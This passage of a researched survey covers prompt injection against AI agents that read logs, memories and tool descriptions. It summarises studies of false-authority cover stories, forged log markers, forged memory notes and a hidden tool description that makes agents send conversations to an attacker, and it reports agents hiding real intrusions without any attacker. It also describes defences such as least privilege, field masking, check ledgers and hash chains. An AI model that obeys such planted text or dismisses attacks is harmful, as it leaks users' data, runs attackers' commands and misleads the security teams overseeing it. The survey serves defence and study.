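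Pasquini and colleagues say that their payloads consistently evaded three detectors, including Microsoft's. They attribute this to wording, since a plausible cause with a plausible remedy has little in common with a typical injection. PromptArmor also had trouble detecting GhostWriter's polite emails. Both explanations probably hold, and together they leave very little for a filter on log text to detect.

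Shah reported the Model Armor result to Google, which replied that bypasses of its guardrails fall outside its reward programme. He also filed a report with Microsoft. In June, Tenet told Sentry about a similar problem with planted error reports. Forkast reports that Sentry called the issue "technically not defensible" and activated a filter for one payload string. An attacker can get past such a filter by changing the string.

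### Restricting what the agent can run

Because neither the model nor the filter reliably recognises the payload, Shah recommends three measures that work after the agent has read it. He tested none of them, so the argument for each is based on how it would deal with the attacks above.

**Least privilege** means giving an agent only the access its task needs. An agent that can read logs but not run commands cannot widen access rights or run an attacker's code, whatever the log contains. This is the strongest of the three because it does not depend on anyone's judgement at the time. In the GhostJacking demonstration, the Cursor agent could read Cloudflare's data through one connection and change it through another, although reviewing a blocked request requires only the first. The drawback is that a read-only agent cannot make repairs. It can also mislead people, as *Poisoning the Watchtower*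 (2026) found with assistants that only analyse security logs.

The passive prompt is not a substitute for this because it left the command tools in place, and Llama used them despite being asked not to.

**Human approval** requires a person to confirm each command that changes anything. It would also catch the mistakes that models made on benign logs. But the person has to recognise a bad repair, and Pasquini and colleagues designed their payloads with this in mind. In one run, the agent accepted the attacker's false explanation that the web server was outdated, then looked up the server's exact version, which the payload had not contained, and added it to its report. An engineer who checked the version would have found it correct, which makes the false diagnosis more convincing. The experiments measured only what the agents proposed or did, so how often engineers would approve such a repair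 is unknown.

**Command checks** are software rules that classify each command before it runs. Shah suggests allowing commands that only read, requiring approval for those that write, and blocking changes to access rights and all shell commands (those typed at the operating system's command line). These rules examine the command, so the log's format no longer matters. LogJack can't be used to measure how well they would work, because it counts a command as dangerous only if it matches a list of patterns, which Shah describes as brittle. A check using the same list would stop every attack the benchmark counts, and the benchmark would miss any attack that got past the check.

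Letting agents read without approval also leaves a security gap. In one attack in *INFUSE*, a fake security audit got an agent to read its cloud credentials and then copy them into a file in the project. Only the copying step writes anything, and a reviewer could mistake it for an ordinary edit. Blocking every shell command is too strict, because engineers do a lot of harmless debugging in the shell and would be tempted to turn the rule off.

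Tenet has released a free tool, agent-jackstop, that puts some of these ideas into practice for Cursor and Claude Code. It requires approval for every command, stops programs from reading credentials and blocks outgoing network connections by default. Blocking connections would stop payloads that download the attacker's code or send data out. It would do less against changes to access rights or DNS records, since an agent that manages a cloud account must be allowed to connect to it.

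### Removing outsiders' text from the logs

Another approach is to keep the payload from reaching the agent. Pasquini and colleagues built AIOpsShield, which first runs their own attack tool against the application with a harmless marker as the payload. An outsider can plant text wherever the marker appears in the logs. A model then writes a template for each such record, and the software replaces the outsider's text with a neutral label before the agent reads it. For example, if someone tries to log in with a paragraph of false repair advice as the username, the agent sees a failed login by user 12. The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one visitor caused forty errors. Human investigators can still read the original text.

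When the researchers repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded. It blocked payloads without having to recognise them, which no guardrail in Shah's tests did. However, any field that the first stage misses remains open to attack, and an update to the application can add new fields. The researchers recommend checking the templates by hand. Another limitation of the tests is that the attacks were written before the defence existed.

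*Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes redesigning the logs. Records contain only fields of a fixed type, such as a service's old and new state, and free text is stored separately. An agent that needs an error message has to ask for it, and receives it marked as untrusted. The paper tested two versions of this design with 50 attacks each, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the agent, and none worked. Zero out of 50 gives an upper bound of 7.1% on the success rate against each version. A second set of runs used GPT-4o as a cross-check. Both models date from 2024, and a company would have to change the software that produces its logs to adopt the design.

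Replacing the outsider's part of a record works only if the rest of the record is genuine. In Tenet's attacks on Sentry and on Datadog, another monitoring service, the attacker wrote the whole record. Both services give websites a key for reporting errors from visitors' browsers, and Tenet found more than 2,700 Datadog keys and nearly 2,400 Sentry keys exposed on the internet. An outsider with one of these keys can submit an invented error with an invented fix. A template that masked outsiders' text would have to mask every browser error report in full, including the genuine ones that engineers need.

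## Security logs that mislead the assistants reading them

Pasquini and colleagues could hide outsiders' text from a debugging agent because engineers rarely need it to repair a fault. A security team can't, because the web address an intruder requested or the username he tried is often the main evidence of what he was doing, and the same field can contain his payload.

Security operations centres use software that gathers logs from servers, firewalls and laptops and raises alerts about suspicious events. Analysts usually get more alerts than they can read, so many teams use a language model to label events, summarise incidents or recommend a response. Unlike the debugging agents in Shah's tests, such an assistant may be unable to run commands. An attacker still benefits if the assistant labels the attack harmless, leaves it out of a summary or advises the team to do nothing.

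Suppose someone types database commands into the search box of the kitchen-equipment shop's website, hoping to copy the customer list. In the User-Agent header of the same request, he adds a note, posing as the shop's security team, that says this is an approved test. The assistant then reads the evidence of the attack and the false note in the same log entry.

The security company LevelBlue showed that failed Windows logins can carry instructions to a model that summarizes the logs. Windows records each failed login with the username and domain that the visitor typed. The documented username limit was 20 characters, but the log kept all 120 characters that a LevelBlue researcher entered in each field. He used the two fields to ask the model to give a different source address and computer name in any summary and not to mention the change. The model's summary then named the payroll computer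 as the source, which would send an analyst to the wrong machine. The stored record still held the real address, so an analyst who opened it could have found the mistake. Microsoft decided that the issue did not meet its threshold for immediate servicing. LevelBlue's demonstration includes one reply from an unnamed model and no success rate.

Security software may shorten or rewrite fields before a model reads them. Seymour's 2026 DEF CON poster, *Poisoning the SOC*, tests which attacker-written fields survive this processing in a real company's system.

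### Four payloads against three tasks

*Poisoning the Watchtower*, published in May 2026, measured how often such payloads work. For each task, the researchers generated 200 log entries, 120 of them malicious and 80 harmless. The malicious entries showed attacks such as database commands in web requests, logins with stolen passwords and data hidden in DNS lookups. The researchers added a payload to each malicious entry, in a randomly chosen field that an outsider could write. They used four classes of payload:

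- A direct override orders the model to ignore its instructions and call the event benign.
- A persona hijack falsely claims authority, for example by posing as a security administrator who has already approved the event.
- Context manipulation imitates the structure of the log. It might forge a marker that ends the log and then add a finished verdict.
- An obfuscated payload puts an order behind a prefix that makes it look like encoded text.

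GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, labelled each entry, summarised it or recommended a response. For labels, the researchers report the suppression rate, the share of malicious entries that the model labelled benign. A summary counted as corrupted if it accepted the planted instruction, left out the attack or judged the activity harmless despite contrary evidence in the log. A recommendation counted as corrupted if it advised no action or discouraged escalation.

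They tested every combination without protection and with three defences:

- Structured prompting puts tags around each field and tells the model that field values are untrusted data.
- Sanitising adds a keyword filter that replaces likely payload text with a placeholder.
- Constrained output combines structured prompting with a fixed set of permitted answers, such as three prewritten recommendations. It does not include the keyword filter.

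This table compares no defence with constrained output:

| Payload | Labels: none | Labels: constrained | Summaries: none | Summaries: constrained | Recommendations: none | Recommendations: constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct override | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% | 9% | 1% |
| False authority | 68% | 33% | 49% | 24% | 34% | 20% |
| Imitated log structure | 17% | 16% | 96% | 38% | 39% | 10% |
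| Obfuscated | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Direct overrides never changed a label under any defence, probably because developers train models to resist that well-known phrasing. False claims of authority suppressed 82 of 120 malicious entries when there was no defence.

The paper reports no run on malicious entries without a payload, but the entries with failed payloads serve as a rough control. The model labelled none of them benign, so the payload probably accounts for nearly all of the 68%. The zeros for obfuscated payloads are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers only added a prefix to readable text and did not encode it.

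Imitated structure had little effect on labels but corrupted almost every summary. A forged verdict has more ways to influence a summary because the model must decide what is important and how to express doubt, whereas a label is a single choice. In one example, the model described an obvious database attack as routine traffic because the text after the forged end marker called it harmless.

### Corrupted summaries without a benign label

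Searching the assistant's output for an explicit benign verdict would not catch these failures. With imitated structure and no defence, 96% of summaries were corrupted, but the researchers counted an explicit benign label in 0% of them. Corrupted summaries could instead mislead by leaving out the attack, softening its description or concluding that nobody needed to act.

The 0% must refer to a separate verdict and not to any use of the word "benign", since the one corrupted summary the paper quotes contains that word. A plain word search would have caught that summary, but it would also flag accurate ones, such as one reporting that a login was not benign. A better check would compare the summary with the original alert to see whether the summary mentions the attack that the detection software found.

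### Average rates and the best payload

Averaged over all payloads and tasks, attacks succeeded 26.6% of the time without a defence and 11.8% with constrained output, the strongest defence by this measure. But half of the combinations averaged use direct overrides or obfuscated payloads, which almost never worked. For false authority and imitated structure alone, the averages are about 51% without a defence and 24% with constrained output.

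An attacker who has tested a similar assistant would choose the payload that works best on it. The last three columns show the rate for the most successful payload in each case:

| Defence | Average, all payloads and tasks | Best payload, labels | Best payload, summaries | Best payload, recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Structured prompting | 17.3% | 17% | 75% | 37% |
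| Sanitising | 13.2% | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Constrained output | 11.8% | 33% | 38% | 20% |

By this measure, sanitising does about as well as constrained output, and structured prompting alone protects labels best. Each rate has a margin of error of roughly 7 to 9 percentage points, so small differences in the table mean little.

Restricting the answers seems to have made one attack more effective. False authority changed 15% of labels with structured prompting and 33% when the researchers also constrained the output. They suggest that a choice between two labels makes a benign label more likely in doubtful cases, although the permitted labels they list include a third, "suspicious". Their result tables cover only malicious entries, so they do not show whether any defence increased false alarms.

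### A simulator built from older findings

The researchers also wrote a simulated analyst, a program that imitates a model's decisions without using a model, and set its success rates from earlier publications on prompt injection. With no defence in place, direct overrides suppressed 92% of malicious entries in the simulation, compared with 0% for the real model.

The simulator was accurate in one case, predicting 95% for imitated structure on undefended summaries, where the real rate was 96%. Overall, it did worse than a guess that every attack would fail. Its predictions were off by an average of 30 percentage points for labels, 22 for recommendations and 27 for summaries. The guess would have been off by 13 points for labels, 13 for recommendations and 26 for summaries.

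Developers train models against published attacks, so old success rates are most likely to be too high for the best-known ones. Estimates can also be too low. The simulator underestimated how often imitated structure would still work once the researchers added defences, so a team that relied on it would have worried about the wrong attack.

The same caution applies to the rates for GPT-4o-mini, which is now an old model. The researchers also used synthetic logs. Real logs contain cut-off fields and vendor-specific formatting, which could help or hinder a payload. The attackers in the study never saw the model's reply, so they could not improve a payload that had failed.

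### A larger benchmark and a small field test

*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, July 2026) reports much higher rates. Its benchmark has 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 contain an attack. The attackers tried to hide activity, create false alarms, extract information or take over the output. Without defences, attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average across three production models, with a maximum of 88.2%. These rates cover more than hiding activity, so they do not show that the models were worse at labelling attacks than GPT-4o-mini.

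Karanjai and colleagues also split payloads across several log entries, a technique they call Context Stitching. A filter that checks each entry separately is given only fragments, but the model reads the entries together and can follow the combined instruction. Split payloads succeeded 76.4% of the time, only seven percentage points below the baseline average. This suggests that a filter should check the same batch of entries that the model will read.

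They then combined input filtering, a hardened system prompt and output checks, which reduced attack success by 90.4%, to 8.4%. The reduction was probably measured from the 88.2% peak, since the same cut from the average would leave 8.0%. An 8.4% success rate is still useful to an outsider, who can easily send more requests.

The size of the batch also matters. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel*, a self-published newsletter report based on an in-house testing tool, tested attacks meant to make summaries direct analysts to an attacker's email address. The attacks succeeded in 362 of 2,250 runs (16.1%) on five small open models. With one poisoned entry among ten, they succeeded in 60.4% of runs. With 100 entries and a payload disguised as a security event, the payload reached the model every time but never worked. In two other conditions the search step never retrieved the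 payload, so those zeros don't show whether the models would have resisted it. The overall rate therefore depends mostly on the chosen conditions. Analysts often narrow their searches to a few suspicious events, and the attacks worked best on such small batches.

### Cover stories on newer models

The most recent evidence comes from *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, November 2026). Canale simulated a large technology company with 35 sources of logs and 26 types of attack. Detection software grouped suspicious events into alerts, and a language model decided whether to close each alert or pass it to an analyst.

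Planted orders of the familiar kind almost never worked. They made Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small Google model, close one case that it would otherwise have kept open, and had no effect on Gemini 4. Canale then gave the attacker a model that could rewrite the payload after seeing each verdict. It could write only in fields that an intruder really controls, such as the name of his program or the reason he gives for an action. The first column below shows how many attacks the models closed without any payload, and the other columns show how many of the remaining attacks the payload made them close:

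| Model | Closed without a payload | Closed after one attempt | Closed after repeated attempts | Repeated attempts, with limits on closing alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 19 of 46 | 22% | 56% (up to eight) | 30% |
| Gemini 4 | 4 of 28 | 17% | 17% (up to four) | 8% |

The successful payloads were cover stories. One presented a debugging program as part of an authorised emergency repair, and another gave a ticket number as the reason for an action. They resemble the false claims of authority that worked on GPT-4o-mini, but contain no order to the model. A system prompt that tells the model to treat log fields as data doesn't help much, because the model can treat a false reason as data and still believe it.

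The percentages are based on few cases. Gemini 4's 17% is 4 of 24 attacks, which gives a 95% interval of about 5% to 37%. The first column also shows that an assistant can hide intrusions without help from the attacker. Across a two-day simulation, the models removed about 90% of false alarms from the analysts' queue, but they also removed 31% to 44% of the attacks that the detection software had found.

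### Separating fields and limiting answers

To keep an attacker's words apart from facts the attacker did not write, *Agentic Cloud Decoys* proposes splitting each log record into fields from the cloud provider, such as the time of a request, and fields from the client, such as a file name. Before the model reads the client's text, software shortens it, replaces special characters and marks it as data. The software that links related events never uses the client's raw text.

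These steps, like OpenClaw's fix for its log headers, make it harder to forge the end of a log but would not stop a short false claim of authority in plain English.

Field separation can still help with such claims if the software tracks who wrote each field. *Poisoning the Watchtower* recommends that a model cite specific fields to support any benign verdict. The check should also reject verdicts that rely on text from the suspect, or the model could simply cite the cover story. Accurate citations are not enough, since the models in Canale's results never cited an event that was missing from the evidence but still dismissed real attacks. Software could also check whether a ticket exists and covers the action, which is more reliable than asking a model whether the story sounds plausible.

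Limiting an assistant's answers works better against some attackers' goals than others. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues, 2026) limits an assistant to blocking an address, deleting a file, stopping a program or doing nothing. This prevents it from carrying out an invented command. But an intruder wants the assistant to do nothing, and an attacker trying to disrupt the company might want an address blocked, so a permitted answer can still help an attacker.

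Gazani and colleagues tested their design on 20 payloads with Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model. A filter based on fixed patterns caught 3, and a check that used the model to look for injections caught 18, or 90% (95% confidence interval about 68% to 99%). Most of the payloads were undisguised attempts to override instructions, change the model's role or trigger an action, and direct overrides had little effect on GPT-4o-mini even without a defence. The test therefore shows little about how well the check would catch an injection with a convincing cover story.

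Another way to limit the model is to decide in advance which alerts it may close. In Canale's complete system, detection software gives each alert a risk score, and anything at 0.9 or above goes straight to an analyst. The model may close the others only if it outputs a confidence score of at least 0.9. A separate route sends rare, severe warnings directly to analysts.

In three simulated periods, the software detected 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those reached analysts whatever the model decided. Gemini 4 hid none of the other 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. An attack usually triggered several alerts, and the model had to close all of them to hide it. When the adaptive attacker targeted seven attacks, he twice got the model to close an alert, but each time another alert about the same attack remained.

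Zero out of seven is weak evidence, since the true rate could be as high as 41%. In three new simulations, the model hid four attacks even though no attacker was trying to mislead it. The rules also depend on the detection software noticing the attack. The software detected only 14 of 81 attacks of types that Canale had not used to tune it.

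## Forged, extra and altered records, and how logs are protected

Most of the records that Canale's models read were accurate, even when an intruder had lied in some of the fields. An attacker can also tamper with the records themselves by inserting an entry for work the agent never did, getting the agent to send an extra log entry to an outsider, or changing or deleting entries afterwards.

### Forged records of finished checks

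Some agents keep notes on their decisions, including which checks they have already run, and read them before similar tasks to avoid repeating work. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* describes an attack on these notes called FARMA. Suppose the kitchen-equipment shop's agent must confirm with the warehouse that a returned blender has arrived before it pays a refund. The attacker adds a note, in the agent's style, that the warehouse has already confirmed this return. The note contains no instruction, but the agent takes it for its own earlier conclusion and pays without checking.

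FARMA's attacker can already write to the agent's memory, for example through a compromised plugin, which is more access than MINJA's attacker has. The attacker inserts three forged entries labelled as the agent's own verified work, then adds ten more rounds of entries that cite the earlier ones as precedent. The added entries make the agent more likely to retrieve at least one forgery. They also defeat A-MemGuard, a defence that discards memories that differ from the majority, because the forgeries become the majority.

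The researchers ran each task with an empty memory and again with a poisoned one. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the safe action the first time and the attacker's action the second time. Each condition had 50 trials. In every trial, on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, a hospital agent imported patient data without validating it. On GPT-4o-mini, a question-answering agent skipped its checks in 52% of trials and a shopping agent in 48%. According to the paper, the rates differed because these two agents could see other evidence when they decided, such as product listings, while the hospital agent could not. The clean runs started from an empty memory, so the forged entries may have had few genuine ones to compete with.

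The paper's own defence, SENTINEL, screens entries before the agent saves them. Its main part scores each entry on five signs of forgery, such as stock phrases, implausibly perfect success records and claims of more past runs than the memory contains. Each sign adds at most 0.2 to the score, and SENTINEL rejects entries that score above 0.5, so an entry must show at least three signs to be rejected. SENTINEL cut the attack's success rate to 6% on the question-answering agent and to zero on the others, and rejected none of 326 genuine entries.

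But FARMA's first entries have exactly three of the signs, so removing any one lowers the score to 0.4 or less. According to the paper, SENTINEL gave no significant protection against an attacker who knew its patterns and reworded the entries.

### Proof-of-Execution Memory

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, a preprint from August, tested reworded forgeries on three models. They rebuilt SENTINEL and compared it with a defence of their own, PoEM, which ignores the wording of memories altogether. The table gives the number of successful attacks out of 300, using the same definition of success as the FARMA paper:

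| Model | No defence | SENTINEL | PoEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 295 | 300 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 294 | 297 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 133 | 133 | 0 |

Without a defence, the original, undisguised forgeries succeeded in all 180 trials on each model. SENTINEL and PoEM both stopped all of them. Rahman and Kim also gave a language model SENTINEL's list of signs and asked it to write forgeries that avoided them. On every model, its first batch of eight notes contained at least one that worked.

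PoEM keeps a separate record, the ledger, of the safety checks that have actually run. Only the code that carries out the agent's actions can write to it, and it adds an entry each time a check runs. An entry contains the action, the subject (such as a particular return), a step number and a code. The software computes the code from those fields, the previous entry's code and a secret key. When the agent proposes to skip a check, the software does the following:

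1. It recomputes the codes for the whole ledger and refuses the skip if any of them does not match.
2. It looks for an entry showing the same check on the same subject, for example the warehouse confirmation for this return.
3. If it finds one, it allows the skip. Otherwise it runs the check.

A forged note about the blender would have no effect because the ledger contains no confirmation for that return. The attacker could create a confirmation only by getting the real check to run, which the shop wants anyway.

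The zeros in the table follow almost directly from this design, since ordinary code makes the final decision. A more informative test used a simpler version that checked only whether the step had run at some point. That version failed against a forged ledger entry and against a genuine check on a different subject, so PoEM needs both the code check and the match on the subject.

Rahman and Kim also tested a defence that accepts only memories validly signed by an authorised component. Reworded attacks still succeeded 99% of the time on both GPT models, because the compromised plugin was authorised to write and could sign its entries. Running every check every time stopped all attacks, but the agent could never use its memory to save work. PoEM allowed every skip that the ledger supported. SENTINEL blocked a third of legitimate skips, because some genuine notes in this test used the same phrases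 as forgeries. With 1,000 entries in the ledger, PoEM took about 1.5 milliseconds, roughly 0.1% of the time one model call takes.

PoEM protects only the decisions that developers connect to it. An old check justifies skipping later checks forever unless developers add an expiry date. The entries also have no field for the result, so a failed check could justify a later skip unless the software records only passed checks.

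Three models are too few to establish Rahman and Kim's conclusion that the threat grows as models improve. They base this on reworded forgeries, which worked far better on the GPT models than on Llama. But in the test with automatically written notes, GPT-4o accepted 77% of the notes, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini accepted all of them.

### An extra log entry for an outsider

*Log-To-Leak*, an October paper by Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026), tests an attack that makes an agent log a conversation to a tool the attacker controls. The attack uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets outside servers offer tools to an agent. The attacker runs one such server, which a user or company has connected to the agent alongside legitimate ones.

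The payload is in the description of a tool on the attacker's server, and the user turn contains nothing malicious. The agent reads the descriptions of all its available tools. After finishing the user's task, it calls the attacker's logging tool and sends it the user's request, the name of the server that handled the request, that server's reply and the agent's answer. It then answers the user as usual. Syed and Yasaei had already found that agents often follow payloads in tool descriptions.

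The researchers used 555 requests across five servers: GitHub for software projects, Mapbox for maps, PayPal for payments, YFinance for market data and Playwright for controlling a browser. They tested four agents, each built on a different model, and averaged the results over five wordings of the payload. They used five metrics:

- The attack success rate is the share of runs in which the logging call comes directly before the final answer.
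- Logging accuracy is the share of the four items that the agent copied correctly, counting only successful attacks. The request and server name must match exactly, while the two replies need only be similar enough.
- The third metric is the change in how many of the user's tasks the agent completes.
- The fourth is the change in how many legitimate calls to the attacker's own server succeed.
- The fifth is the change in the number of tokens the agent uses.

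The attack success rates were:

| Agent | GitHub | Mapbox | PayPal | YFinance | Playwright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.6% | 77.1% | 86.0% | 84.0% | 78.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.5% | 99.9% | 96.2% | 99.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 86.6% | 95.2% | 89.6% | 93.5% |

GPT-5 produced invalid tool calls on the two servers where it scored zero and completed none of the ordinary tasks there either, so those zeros do not show resistance. For the other 18 combinations, logging accuracy was between 77% and 96%. The measure counts a loosely paraphrased reply as a miss, so a copy scored as inaccurate can still leak private information.

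Legitimate calls to the attacker's server succeeded about as often as before. Token use rose in 13 of the 18 combinations, by up to 44,200 tokens. In 16 of them, the share of user tasks completed changed by less than seven percentage points, so a user who looked only at the answers would usually see nothing wrong. The other two both involved GPT-5, whose completion rate fell from 72.1% to 50.6% on GitHub and from 51.0% to 32.6% on Mapbox. On YFinance and Playwright, the agents completed only 11–22% of tasks even without the attack, so the small changes there are weak evidence of how the attack would affect a working agent.

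The wording mattered most for GPT-4o. On GitHub, a description containing only an instruction to use the logging tool succeeded at most 12.4% of the time. Adding when in the task to log, a formal reason and a claim that the step was compulsory raised the best result to 66.8%. Claude Sonnet 4 followed even the unstructured payloads almost every time.

Hu and colleagues tried several defences on GPT-4o with the GitHub server, where the undefended rate was 62.6%:

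| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Prompt sandwiching, which repeats the instructions after outside text | Attack succeeded in 59.6% of runs |
| GPT-4o as an auditor of tool descriptions | Flagged 11% of malicious descriptions; the rest succeeded in 55.4% of runs |
| IPIGuard, which checks calls against a graph of how tools depend on each other | Attack succeeded in 60.5% of runs |
| DataSentinel, an injection detector | Missed all 100 malicious descriptions |
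| A detector that examines a model's internal activations | Flagged 91 of 100 malicious descriptions and 136 of 159 genuine ones |

Filtering is difficult here because genuine descriptions also tell an agent when and how to use a tool. Hu and colleagues therefore suggest that the software running the agent should require separate approval for calls that would send one server's data to another, or that the answer doesn't need. They did not test this, but it has the advantage that the data's destination is visible however the description is worded.

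The researchers also saw the extra call in two real products, Cursor with GPT-5.1 and Claude Desktop with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tried only one configuration of each, so this does not indicate how common the problem is. The attack fails if nobody connects the attacker's server, so reviewing new servers is a useful defence.

### Hash chains

An intruder who gets into the shop's systems might want to change a log after the fact, for example to hide a refund. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. It relies on a hash function, H, which turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length. Changing one character produces a completely different fingerprint, and finding a second text with the same fingerprint is not practical. Each entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

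h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

The example below uses invented fingerprints, much shorter than real ones, and starts the chain from a fixed value of 0000. The intruder changes the refund in the second entry from 150 euros to 15. An auditor then recomputes the chain from the beginning.

| Entry | Original text | Stored fingerprint | Recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent looks up order 118 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
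| 2 | Agent refunds 150 euros | a93f | 0b6d |
| 3 | Agent emails the customer | 52d8 | e417 |

The second entry no longer matches its stored fingerprint. If the intruder replaces a93f with 0b6d, the third entry no longer matches its own, because that fingerprint depends on the second. He can avoid this only by replacing every later fingerprint. The log would then be consistent again, but it would end in e417 instead of 52d8, so an auditor who had kept a copy of 52d8 elsewhere would see that the log had changed.

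*VCT* (2026), which applies hash chains to conversations with language models, credits Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey with an early audit-log scheme of this kind. The method detects tampering but does not prevent it.

Deleting the end of a log is harder to detect. The first two entries in the example form a valid chain on their own, so nothing in the log shows that a third existed. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening AI systems that design genomes, therefore recommends keeping the latest fingerprint and the number of entries outside the log.

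Adding a secret key to the calculation also helps, because an intruder without the key cannot compute replacement fingerprints. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a keyed chain with 500 tampering attempts of five kinds, including edits, deletions and reordering, and detected them all. An intruder who also steals the key can rewrite the log undetected unless somebody holds an outside copy of the latest fingerprint.

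### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, published in September, built a logging system around this idea for agents that take thousands of actions. Each entry has eight fields:

- the action the model proposed
- the rules that software checked, and the verdicts
- any human approval
- the command that ran
- its effects
- the sources the agent had read
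- the versions of the code involved
- any other agent that had delegated the task

The system encrypts the full contents and stores them separately, so the chain itself contains only fingerprints and basic details such as the time and the tool's name. It groups events into batches, normally of 100, and combines their fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one fingerprint remains for the batch. Computer scientists call this structure a Merkle tree. To prove that one event belongs to a batch of 100, the operator needs to supply only seven other fingerprints. Each batch's final fingerprint also includes the previous batch's:

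R(t) = H(M(t), R(t−1))

Here M(t) is the fingerprint from the tree for batch *t*. The system publishes R(t) on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. The shop and its courier company therefore don't have to trust each other's servers if they disagree about what an agent did.

Bindschaedler and colleagues added these layers one at a time. They made ten attempts at each kind of tampering on a simulated log of 10,000 events. In a fork, someone creates two versions of a log with the same beginning.

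| System | Median time per event | Storage per event | Edits and deletions detected | Forks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text log | 20.3 µs | 272 bytes | 0% | 0% |
| Eight fields, compact format | 6.0 µs | 476 bytes | 0% | 0% |
| With hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 bytes | 90% | 0% |
| With batches | 48.8 µs | 512 bytes | 100% | 0% |
| With published fingerprints | 47.6 µs | 512 bytes | 100% | 100% |

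A microsecond (µs) is a millionth of a second, so the median delay is negligible compared with almost any tool call. Roughly one event in a hundred took longer, about 30 milliseconds, because the system had to close a batch and sign a blockchain transaction. The hash chain alone did not detect changes to the last event, because no later entry depended on it.

Publishing 1,000 batch fingerprints, enough for 100,000 events, would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. These estimates combine computing work measured on a test network with assumed prices. Smaller batches cost more but leave an intruder less time to alter events before the system publishes their fingerprint. At one event per second, reducing the batch size from 100 to ten shortens that window from 100 seconds to ten and raises the cost of covering 100,000 events on the low-cost blockchain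 to $22.95.

The fixed fields also make the log easier to search. The researchers planted a prompt injection in a simulated log, then looked for the safety check that had examined the harmful action. A text search returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search of the structured fields returned only the relevant entry. The researchers wrote both the failures and the queries themselves, and a mature logging product would probably do better than plain text search.

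### Intact records that are false or incomplete

A valid chain shows that nobody has changed an entry since the system stored it, but the entry could have been false from the start. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding a hash chain to the coding agent aider and modifying the software to write false records. In 14 runs it left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs.

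Records can also be incomplete without any tampering. SWE-agent, another coding agent, saved incomplete records in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, leaving out tool calls the model had made. For example, when the model sent several calls at once, the software rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) illustrates the difference between these two properties with an invented case. An agent's signed log lists three emails to outsiders, and every signature and fingerprint is valid. The company's mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through, shows four. The log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. The signed log alone can't show which happened, because an entry that was never written leaves no gap in the chain.

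Zhao and colleagues propose keeping a second record, written by a system that neither the agent nor its operators control. Dai and colleagues tested this approach by recording everything that passed between the agent software and the model, then comparing that recording with the agent's own record. This caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Of three language models that read the agent's own record instead, the best noticed 49% of alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of clean records. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record outsiders can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

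From 2 December 2027, Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require many high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. Zhao and colleagues point out that the article does not specify which records would settle a given claim about a system, or who should write them.

Poisoned text passes all of these checks because the visitor who types a false repair procedure into the shop's order page really did send it. The log entry is accurate, the chain is valid, and a second record at the web server would contain the same words. Deleting the entry to remove the payload would break the chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls which tools an agent may use, avoids this by computing its chain from fingerprints of the contents, so operators can erase the contents after a set period without breaking the chain. The system does this for privacy, but the same design would let a security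 team erase a planted command.

Until someone erases the text, the agent needs some other reason to distrust it. *MutMem* (2026) describes MemLineage, a system that signs each memory, tracks which earlier entries it came from, and stops text from outside from authorising sensitive actions. This addresses the question a hash chain leaves open, but it depends on reliable information about each memory's source. Rahman and Kim's test of signed memories shows how that can fail, because their attacker controlled a plugin with write permission.
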